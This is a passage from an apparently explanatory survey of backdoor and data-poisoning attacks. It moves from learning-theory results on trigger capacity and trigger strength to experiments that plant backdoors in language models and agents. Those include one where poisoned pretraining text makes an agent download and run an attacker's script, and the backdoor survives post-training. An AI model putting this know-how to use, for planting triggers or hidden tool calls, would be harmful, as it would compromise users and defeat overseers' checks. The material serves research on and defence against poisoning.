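The first condition helps hide the attack, because the owner sees a training error of zero. If there are enough clean examples, $\hat h$ is also accurate on ordinary inputs.

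### Memorization capacity

A backdoor needs a function that is right on ordinary inputs and wrong on triggered ones. Memorization capacity measures how much room a class has for such exceptions. It is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ disjoint, nonempty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some $\hat h\in\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x)=b_i \ \text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1 .$$

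Ordinary inputs must fall in each $X_i$ with probability zero, since otherwise one of the two labels would reduce accuracy. Manoj and Blum therefore call these sets irrelevant. The capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, because a class that can label $k$ sets in every possible way can also label one point from each set in every possible way.

The only sets that matter to the attacker are those a trigger can produce by changing all the ordinary inputs whose true label is not $t$. Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity over these sets is at least one, an attack exists that needs on the order of $(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\ln(1/\delta))/\alpha$ poisoned examples. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets the conditions.

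The proof of the first result applies PAC learning twice, once to the clean examples and once to the poisoned ones. Positive capacity means that some function classifies ordinary inputs correctly and outputs $t$ on triggered ones, so the learner can reach zero training error on both groups. Each group is a random sample of its own kind of input, so any function that achieves this is also nearly always correct on new ordinary inputs and nearly always outputs $t$ on new triggered ones. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once, each with its own target.

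For the second result, let $X$ be the set of triggered inputs. If ordinary inputs fall in $X$ with positive probability, a successful attack makes the learner wrong on most of $X$, and clean accuracy drops. If they fall in $X$ with probability zero, a successful attack needs a function that labels $X$ as $t$ and is right on ordinary inputs. But $h^*$ gives $X$ the other label, so the class can label $X$ either way and its capacity is at least one.

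The number of poisoned examples in the first result doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, so the poison share $\eta$ can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow. Later work on linear models claims success with a single poisoned example.

### Linear classifiers with an unused direction

Suppose each input is a pair $(x_1,x_2)$. In ordinary data $x_1$ lies between 1 and 5 or between −5 and −1, and $x_2$ is always 0, like a corner pixel that is dark in every photograph. The true label is the sign of $x_1$. The attacker's trigger adds 1 to $x_2$, and the target label is 1.

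The classifier $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+10x_2)$ is right on all ordinary inputs, because the second term is zero. On a triggered input, the second term adds 10, which outweighs any $x_1$, so the output is always 1. With −10 in place of 10, the output would always be −1. The class can therefore label the triggered inputs either way, so its capacity is at least one.

Manoj and Blum prove more generally that if ordinary inputs occupy only $q$ of $d$ dimensions and the attacker can add any vector, the capacity of linear classifiers is at least $d-q$. When $d$ is large enough compared with $q$, the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are free, because a random direction lies almost entirely outside the ones in use and works as a trigger with high probability.

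The trigger can also be very faint. The classifier $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+1000x_2)$ responds in the same way as before even if the trigger adds only 0.01 to $x_2$. Limiting the size of the learner's weights can block such triggers. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest ordinary input, and suppose the learner is trained to score at least 1 on every example labelled 1 and at most −1 on every example labelled −1, using weights $w$ of length at most $1/\gamma$. To fit both an ordinary input $x$ labelled −1 and its triggered copy $T(x)$ labelled 1, it needs $w\cdot(T(x)-x)\ge 2$, which is impossible unless the trigger has length at least $2\gamma$. With enough poison from a trigger no longer than $\gamma$, the training loss therefore stays above zero, which the owner can take as a warning. However, the owner has to know the margin of the clean data to set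 the limit.

### A problem with no room for a backdoor

Now suppose ordinary inputs fill a disc and the class contains only straight lines through its centre. Every line except the true boundary mislabels two wedges that both contain ordinary data, so the capacity is zero. If the data are uniform, turning the boundary by one degree mislabels 0.56% of inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is zero in any number of dimensions, for data that reach every part of a bounded convex region.

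Data that fill the whole space are not enough to prevent a backdoor if the class of functions is too flexible. For example, the data might be numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the functions might be allowed to switch between the two labels up to 21 times. If the true function switches only once, the capacity is at least 10, because the learner has 20 switches left and needs two to make an exception at a single point. This surplus is the "excess capacity" in the title of Manoj and Blum's paper.

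The immunity that follows from zero capacity is also limited, because the theorem excludes only attacks that don't reduce clean accuracy. The threshold classifiers from earlier have zero capacity. But suppose the true cut-off is 0.5, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the trigger moves every number above the cut-off to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.501. The attacker adds 50 of these triggered numbers, labelled 0, to 10,000 clean examples. Only about ten clean examples lie in that range, so the learner makes fewer mistakes if it moves its cut-off to about 0.501. The backdoor then works on nearly every triggered input, while clean accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which few owners would notice.

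### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum also ask whether a learner must find the poison in order to resist it. They measure resistance by robust loss, the share of examples that a function gets wrong under at least one allowed trigger:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{T}\ \mathbf{1}\big[h(T(x))\neq y\big].$$

Leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed trigger, so a function with low robust loss on new data is accurate, and no allowed trigger changes its answers much. Robust generalisation means learning such a function from partly poisoned data. Filtering means deleting enough poison that minimising the robust loss on the remaining data produces such a function. A filter can therefore succeed without deleting all the poison.

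A solution to either task gives a solution to the other. One direction is simple, since a learner with a good filter deletes what the filter flags and minimises the robust loss on the rest. This works for $\eta$ up to 1/3 if the filter keeps nearly all the clean examples. For the reverse direction, a defender with a robust learner can build a filter like this:

1. Minimise the robust loss on all the data, and keep everything if the loss is already low.
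2. Otherwise, split the data at random into two halves and run the robust learner on each.
3. Use each of the two resulting classifiers to label the half it has not seen.
4. Delete every example whose given label differs from the classifier's answer.

The classifier correctly labels a stop sign with a sticker, which contradicts the poisoned label, so the filter deletes that example. It deletes few clean examples because the classifier is accurate on them. This direction covers $\eta$ up to 1/6 and requires a learner that tolerates twice the actual share of poison, partly because one half may receive more poison than the other. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to their analysis.

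The result applies even to a learner that never looks for poison, such as one that takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, concludes that robust learning requires filtering, at least indirectly.

The assumptions are strong, though. The learner must know the full set of allowed triggers and that none of them changes a true label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that a detector needs this kind of outside information. The robust loss must also have a finite VC dimension, so that a low value on a large sample predicts a low value on new data. Even then, the equivalence concerns how much data the two tasks need, and extends to computing time only where the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and some simple sets of triggers.

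Under the same assumptions, Manoj and Blum show that adversarial training can reveal poison. Adversarial training minimises the robust loss, usually by searching for the most damaging allowed change to each example. If the final loss is low, the classifier resists the backdoor. If it is high, the training set contains contradictions, because adding the trigger should leave the label unchanged according to the clean examples but change it according to the poisoned ones. In an MNIST experiment, the robust training loss of neural networks rose with the share of poison, and networks with low robust training loss also had low robust test loss.

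### How far a trigger has to move the data

Memorization capacity gives a yes-or-no answer, and it depends on whether triggered inputs fall exactly where ordinary data have probability zero. Real data usually thin out gradually. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, calculate what happens when triggered and ordinary inputs overlap. (The federated-learning study was by a different Wang.)

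Their trigger is constant, meaning it adds the same vector to every input: $T(x)=x+su$, where the unit vector $u$ is the trigger's direction and $s$ is its strength. The attacker poisons each training example with probability $\eta$ and labels the poisoned ones 0, whatever their true label. The learner estimates the probability that an input has label 1.

Let $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{trig}}$ be the poisoned model's average errors on ordinary and triggered inputs, and $r$ its average error on new data from the same poisoned mixture. If error means the absolute difference between the estimated and the correct probability, the upper bounds are

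$$R_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{r+C H}{1-\eta},\qquad R_{\text{trig}}\le\frac{r+C H}{\eta}.$$

$C$ is a constant, and $H$ is the probability that an ordinary input lies at least $s/4$ from the mean of its class along the direction $u$, taken for whichever class makes it larger. The lower bounds, with further constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, are

$$R_{\text{clean}}\ge C_1\,\eta\, G-C_2\, r,\qquad R_{\text{trig}}\ge C_1(1-\eta)\,G-C_2\, r .$$

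$G$ is the lowest density of triggered class 1 inputs near the ordinary centre of that class. The bounds assume that each class becomes less dense away from its mean. The upper bounds also exclude short triggers that point from class 0 towards class 1.

For many learners, $r$ shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, but $H$ and $G$ do not change. If $G$ is above zero, some region contains both ordinary inputs labelled 1 and triggered inputs labelled 0, and no model can classify both correctly. A large poison share $\eta$ then harms clean accuracy, while a small one weakens the backdoor.

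#### Why low-variance directions work best

The attacker wants as little overlap as possible from a trigger of a given length. The overlap depends on that length measured in standard deviations of the ordinary data, so the best direction is the one in which those data vary least. Wang and colleagues prove this for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the low-variance directions tend to be fine patterns in which adjacent pixels differ.

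They illustrate it with two classes in a plane. Label 0 has its centre at (3, 0) and label 1 at (−3, 0), and both have a variance of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. A trigger of length 3 along the second axis moves a class by 4.2 standard deviations, so a line halfway between the old and new positions leaves about 1.7% of each group on the wrong side. The same trigger along the first axis moves the class by only 1.7 standard deviations and leaves 19% of each group on the wrong side.

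Wang and colleagues trained on 100 points from these classes, with $\eta$ = 20%, using a method that averages the labels of nearby points. They tried five trigger directions and lengths of 1, 3 and 5. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed along the second axis, and longer triggers reduced the error on both ordinary and triggered inputs.

The attacker's preference for low-variance directions can also make the poison easier to detect, because whitening, as in the filter by Hayase and colleagues, exposes a gap of many clean standard deviations. But their filter measures the gap in the learned representation, where a direction with low variance among the pixels may no longer have low variance.

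#### The shortest trigger that works

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the number of training examples $n$ grows, the poisoned model's errors on ordinary and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's error on ordinary inputs. For Gaussian data that vary in every direction, the square of the trigger's length $s$ must then grow in proportion to $\ln n$. The overlap $H$ falls roughly like $e^{-s^2/(32\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along the trigger. If the clean model's error falls like $n^{-g}$, $H$ falls at least as fast once $s^2\ge 32g\sigma^2\ln n$.

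This does not mean that more data protects a model from an ordinary trigger. An attack that works 99% of the time counts as unsuccessful under this definition if the clean model's error eventually falls far below 1%, but it would still be useful to the attacker.

If ordinary data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. This agrees with the linear example above. Both results assume that the learner can react to a tiny change, which a limit on its weights would prevent.

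### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

A longer trigger never hurts the attacker in the bounds of Wang and colleagues, which assume the same trigger in training and in use. A real attacker may have more freedom in training, because few people may ever look at a particular training image, while a sticker on a stop sign has to look harmless. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the test trigger's strength $s_{\text{test}}$ fixed and varies the training strength $s$.

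In their model, the labels 1 and −1 are equally common, and the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ or $-\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The attacker takes examples with the label −1, amounting to a share $\eta$ of the training set, adds $su$ to each and changes its label to 1. The learner chooses weights $w$ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 ,$$

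where $L$ is a convex loss, such as the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and $\lambda>0$ penalises large weights. The number of input dimensions $p$ grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$, with ratio $\kappa=p/n$. Classical theory assumes instead that $n$ is much larger than $p$.

With $\sigma^2=w^{\top}\Sigma w$, and $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$, the two outcomes are

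$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{test}}\,(u\cdot w)-\mu\cdot w}{\sigma}\right).$$

The test strength multiplies $u\cdot w$, the model's weight on the trigger direction. The training strength acts only by changing what the model learns.

#### Attack success reaches a peak

Suppose the learner has to raise its score on a poisoned example by 2 to fit the wrong label. If the training trigger has strength 0.5, this takes a weight of 4 in the trigger direction, and a test trigger of strength 0.5 also raises the score by 2. If the training trigger has strength 5, a weight of 0.4 is enough, but the same test trigger then raises the score by only 0.2, so the model responds to it too weakly. A very faint training trigger also fails, because at a strength of 0.05 the learner would need a weight of 40, which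 the penalty on large weights discourages.

For squared loss, $L(z)=\tfrac12(1-z)^2$, Flynn and colleagues derive the curve

$$u\cdot w\approx\frac{a\,s}{b+c\,s^2},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and do not depend on $s$. It peaks at $s=\sqrt{b/c}$ and then falls roughly like $1/s$. The derivation assumes that the trigger direction has almost no overlap with the difference between the classes, as is usual for two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions. For logistic and similar losses, they prove that a peak exists at some finite strength. Far beyond it, adding more poison can even weaken the response to the trigger, at least with squared loss.

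#### Clean accuracy rises

Poisoned examples with a faint trigger look like ordinary examples with wrong labels, so they pull the weights away from the true difference between the classes. With a stronger trigger, the model can fit them using a small weight in a separate direction, leaving the other weights for the ordinary task. Flynn and colleagues prove this for logistic and similar losses in the classical setting, where examples far outnumber dimensions. As the trigger strength $s$ grows without limit, the weights approach those the learner would have chosen without the poisoned examples.

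Better alignment with $\mu$ does not automatically raise accuracy, because doubling all the weights changes no answers. When the trigger's own contribution is small, the variance in the accuracy formula is roughly

$$\sigma^2\approx k\,(\mu\cdot w)^2+\zeta ,$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\zeta$ is the noise that the weights pick up from a limited training set. Without $\zeta$, the alignment cancels out of $\mu\cdot w/\sigma$ and clean accuracy does not change. With it, stronger alignment lifts the signal above the noise. This noise is proportional to $\kappa$, so classical theory misses the effect. When Flynn and colleagues used the means and covariance of real CIFAR-10 images, with $\kappa$ at about 0.32, $\zeta$ accounted for 19.7% of the variance.

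#### The best direction is again the one with least variance

At a given training strength, squared loss gives the trigger the most weight along the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the smallest eigenvalue, because ordinary data vary least in that direction and so constrain the weight least. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, although the proofs are quite different. But the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weight finite even where the data do not vary at all, so an arbitrarily faint trigger no longer works.

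A strong training trigger helps the defender only if the attacker chooses it badly. An attacker who knows the curve can choose the trigger strength at its peak, and one who can train a similar model can search for that strength by trial and error. Flynn and colleagues do not propose a defence.

### Checks on real images

Wang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. Each poisoned image had a small square patch in the corner. They varied the patch's pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and used the same value in training and testing.

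| Pixel value | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, attack success | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

Both measures mostly rise with the strength of the patch, as the bounds predict. The clean accuracy of 82% on MNIST is surprisingly low for a training set with only 5% poison, so something other than overlap may have contributed.

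Their check on direction is weaker. They compared a BadNets patch with three less visible attacks, including the two by Qi and colleagues, and found that the less visible attacks caused larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions. But they calculated relative change by dividing the change by the standard deviation, which makes any given change look larger where the variance is small. They also present the result as confirming that these attacks are more effective than BadNets, but in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, the ordinary patch succeeded more often than either of the new attacks.

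Flynn and colleagues used two CIFAR-10 classes, planes and cars, with $\eta$ = 5%, $s_{\text{test}}$ = 0.5 and a 2×2-pixel trigger. For logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with logistic loss, the results on the real images, the results on artificial Gaussian data with matching statistics, and the theoretical curves agreed closely. They then trained a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over 25 runs. Clean accuracy again rose with the training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. When they varied the trigger's direction, low-variance directions worked best.

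### From simple models to deep networks

These theories all describe a learner that fits the poisoned data without checking the labels. The attacker chooses the trigger in advance, and the proofs cover function classes with limited VC dimension, smooth statistical estimators or linear models. Deep networks differ from these settings, and the differences affect some conclusions more than others.

Large networks can fit random labels, so there is little reason to expect their memorization capacity to be zero in practice. That fits the success of many attacks, but it also means that an owner can't use capacity to judge which of two large networks is safer. The number of poisoned examples in the theorem is no better a guide. It grows with the VC dimension, which can exceed the size of the training set when a network has millions of weights, yet Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 photographs.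 Manoj and Blum warn that their result on adversarial training does not automatically cover deep learning, because VC dimension does not explain why neural networks do well on new data, and their attack theorem depends on the same kind of argument.

A network that can fit random labels can also memorise each poisoned image separately instead of learning the trigger. Both solutions have zero training error, so ERM doesn't favour either. In experiments the network usually learns the trigger, presumably because the training algorithm can learn one shared pattern more easily than it can memorise hundreds of separate images. A theory of backdoors in deep networks would have to explain this result, and none of these papers does.

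Wang and colleagues' theory also assumes a constant trigger, meaning a fixed vector added to the input. Some attacks instead warp the image or compute a different pattern for each one. The theory allows the input $x$ to be a learned representation instead of raw pixels, but a fixed change in pixels need not cause a fixed change in the representation, and training on the poison also changes the representation. Wang and colleagues extend the theory to generative models and report that a trigger word in a translation system worked more than 96% of the time. This result supports the theory only loosely, because inserting a word is not obviously the same as adding a fixed vector.

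The conclusions about trigger strength and direction are better supported, because Flynn and colleagues tested them directly on a deep network. Their tests covered only two classes, one poison share and one test strength. On a larger task, the peak could occur at a different training strength, which the linear formula can't predict.

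## Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

Most guarantees for attacks and defences fix the poison share $\eta$, so an attacker facing ten times as much data needs ten times as much poison. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a share of 0.1% is 260 million tokens, about the length of two thousand novels. If a fixed number of examples is enough, more data makes the attack easier, since the attacker has more places to put the same poison. Manoj and Blum's attack theorem suggests that a fixed number can be enough, because the number of poisoned examples it requires doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

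### When one example is enough

The one-poison hypothesis holds that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a single example, without seeing the other training data and without much reducing accuracy on clean data. The hypothesis has been proved for linear models, and the proof is easiest to follow when the clean data have no component in some direction.

Suppose the learner chooses weights $w$ to minimise

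$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i\big),$$

where the labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1 and $C$ sets how much the loss counts against the penalty on large weights. Let $u$ be a unit vector with $u\cdot x=0$ for every clean input. The attacker adds one example, $x_p=ru$, with the label 1. Now split the weights into $w=v+au$, where $v$ is at right angles to $u$. The clean examples depend only on $v$ and the poisoned one only on $a$, so the problem splits in two. The first part is ordinary training on clean data. The second is to minimise

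$$\tfrac12a^2 + C\max(0,\,1-ar), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=\min\!\left(Cr,\,\tfrac1r\right).$$

Once the poisoned example has length $r\ge 1/\sqrt C$, the model gives it a score of 1. With $C=1$, a length of 1 is enough. If clean scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, adding $B x_p$ to any input at test time raises its score by $B$, so the result can't be negative. The weight $a$ has no effect on clean inputs, so the model answers them exactly as it would have without the poison. As the poisoned example gets longer, $a$ rises and then falls like $1/r$, as in Flynn and colleagues' curve.

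The size $n$ of the dataset does not appear in this condition, but $C$ can depend on it. Many learners average the loss instead of summing it, as in Flynn and colleagues' formula, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. This is equivalent to setting $C=1/(\lambda n)$, so the poisoned example needs a length of $\sqrt{\lambda n}$. The attacker still needs only one example, but it must be longer when the dataset is larger. At $\lambda=0.01$, the required length is 10 for ten thousand examples and 100 for a million.

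Real data may use every direction a little. The attacker can then pick a direction at random, because in a space with many dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given input. Let $R$ be the length of the longest clean input, and let $\tau$ be an upper limit on the size of the cosine between the chosen direction and any clean input. The proof for linear classifiers then requires

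$$r>\tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\right).$$

At $\tau=0$ the required length reduces to $1/\sqrt C$. Otherwise it is roughly $n\tau R$ for large $n$. For 1,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, $\tau$ has to be about 0.144 for 95% confidence, so the guarantee requires a poisoned example about 144 times as long as the longest real image, which a plot of the input lengths would reveal.

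To calculate the length, the attacker must know $n$, $R$, $C$, the learning algorithm and a bound on the model's outputs, but doesn't need to know any individual training example. Linear regression is harder to attack because the attacker needs the model to output a particular number, not just the right sign. The proof therefore also assumes that the attacker can query the finished model to scale the trigger.

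The result extends to networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, provided that the units have no bias terms (added constants). Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $k$ multiplies its output by $k$, so

$$f(x+k\,x_p)=k\,f\!\left(x_p+\tfrac{x}{k}\right).$$

For large $k$, the sign depends only on the network's output for $x_p$. The attacker therefore needs the network to learn that one example, and can then use a strong enough trigger on any input. The proof assumes very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Such networks behave much like linear models, and most networks in use don't meet this condition.

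In experiments with linear classifiers and small ReLU networks, a single poisoned example was enough to make the backdoor work on every triggered input. In the largest image experiment, the classifiers learned to separate vehicles from animals in 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases. Measured as vectors, the poisoned examples could be far shorter than the proof requires, and the one used on CIFAR-10 was no longer than the longest clean image. But the trigger added at test time was about four times that length, and a sticker in a photograph probably could not produce so large a change.

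### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

Someone attacking a language model can't make one document arbitrarily strong, because a word is either in a text or not. The evidence for language models comes from experiments. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models (trained them from scratch to predict text) with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes also had runs with half and twice as much data.

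Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this effect by the rise in perplexity when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts, and judged that a rise above 50 made the text noticeably worse.

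Training on 250 poisoned documents backdoored every model and raised perplexity by more than 200, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

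Model size and data volume grew together across most of this range, so their effects are hard to separate. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. At a fixed model size, the runs from scratch varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. Other experiments help separate the effects. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, the runs had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower shares had trained on far more clean text.

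#### Fine-tuning

The widest comparison comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When Souly and colleagues planted the same language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger. A formula fitted to those runs gives the success rate for $m$ poisoned examples among $n$ as

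$$0.86\,n^{-0.86^{m}}.$$

Under this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000, so the required share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. The number of poisoned examples grows only like $\log\log n$, which is why the paper's title uses the term "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same range.

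In the Llama experiments, the number of harmful requests paired with refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples. The data that grew a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which hardly conflict with the backdoor, so we can't tell from these runs whether many extra refusals would weaken the backdoor. The language-switch runs are better evidence because their additional data were English answers to English questions, which is the behaviour the trigger had to override.

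Other training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training batch also raised the number, perhaps because a backdoor requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Order mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor therefore depends on the training procedure.

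### From gibberish to harmful actions

Souly and colleagues list three open problems: whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant), whether more complex behaviours need more data, and how to defend against small numbers of poisoned examples. Their own results on survival were discouraging for the attacker. They took models that already had the language-switch backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 nearly removed it from Pythia.

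Gibberish is convenient for research because it is harmless and easy to measure before a model can follow instructions, but it is also a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes training-data poisoning more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. The largest model in the experiments was also much smaller than frontier models.

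*SilentCall* (2026) tests a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent (a model that can act through other software) makes hidden tool calls. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model, used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded with any amount of benign data, although 750 could be as much as 49% of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

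Grouping these runs by share showed no steady trend, which supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters. But that number is over ten times what the language switch needed in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the amount of benign data varied only fourfold. *SilentCall* also finds that benign data keep the backdoor dependent on its trigger. If the poisoned examples outnumber the benign ones, the behaviour is no longer hidden. The share therefore still affects whether the backdoor stays hidden, even if it has little effect on whether the model learns the behaviour.

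#### A backdoor that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both survival and complexity in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained each on only clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's machine.

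Most of their success came from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, instead of showing a conversation in which an assistant obeys the trigger. These documents did not look like an attack. The researchers suspected that clean post-training would teach the model to use tools without correcting what it had learned about the rule. The table gives results for these documents after all post-training, at a poison share of 0.1%.

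| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than single-attempt success rates would be, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per attempt, which is still a serious weakness in an agent that often encounters the trigger. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

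The backdoor hardly weakened during post-training. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The rate was low right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the agent's format, so a test at that point would have missed most of the danger.

At 0.1%, the attacker supplied about 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as many as in the 250 gibberish documents. Hu and colleagues also tried shares down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the total in the gibberish documents. At that share, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still worked some of the time, in a single training run. So that amount of poison can cause some harmful behaviour that survives post-training, but the high success rates came with far more.

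This experiment can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from that of their number, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the two varied together. Larger models were easier to backdoor on identical data, which supports the idea that model size offset the dilution of poisoned examples in Souly and colleagues' runs.

The pattern may not hold for every behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size. Backdoors that switch off refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters and were weak at 4 billion or fewer. Backdoors that cause misclassification worked almost perfectly on the smallest models, but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, the model most vulnerable to the refusal attack. Backdoors that slant the sentiment of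 an answer failed completely at 7 and 70 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples needed to plant one behaviour in one family of models is a poor estimate of the number needed for other behaviours or families.

### Why dilution may matter so little

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose a mechanism. They study how strong a trigger must be at a given poison share, using two Gaussian classes and a model small enough to solve exactly:

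$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(q\cdot x)^2+c.$$

The squared term is a simple feature that detects movement along the direction $q$. In a linear model $\beta$ is zero, while $q$ turns towards the trigger in a model that learns features.

Let the trigger have strength $s$ in both training and use. In the linear model, a small poison share gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to $\eta s$. A triggered input moves a distance $s$ in that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $\eta s^2$. With the squared feature, training sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\eta s^2$, and the triggered input changes the feature by about $s^2$, for a total effect proportional to $\eta s^4$. To keep the attack equally successful as $\eta$ shrinks, the attacker needs

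$$s\propto\eta^{-1/2}\ \text{ without feature learning},\qquad s\propto\eta^{-1/4}\ \text{ with it}.$$

With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the linear model but only 3.2 times as strong in the other model. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\eta^2$ in both. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers than networks with fixed features at every poison share.

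Seddik and Seddik describe this as consistent with the near-constant count, but it only partly explains that count. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, $\eta$ falls as $1/n$, and the trigger's strength must still grow as $n^{1/4}$. Twenty times more data would require a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times in the linear model. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger text throughout. Their larger models may have compensated by learning more from each example, but the theory doesn't include model size. It also simplifies training by fixing $q$ in the direction most sensitive to the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained everything together, the overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of its maximum.

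### What a fixed count does to the guarantees

Suppose an attacker always supplies 250 documents. The table shows what happens to two of the earlier conditions for detection as the dataset grows, where $N$ is the total number of documents.

| | 250 in 1 million | 250 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Poison share $\eta$ | 0.025% | 0.000025% |
| Gap required by the spectral condition $6\sigma^2/\eta$ | 155σ | 4,900σ |
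| $N\eta^2$, which should be large for Pichler and colleagues' detector | 0.06 | 0.00006 |

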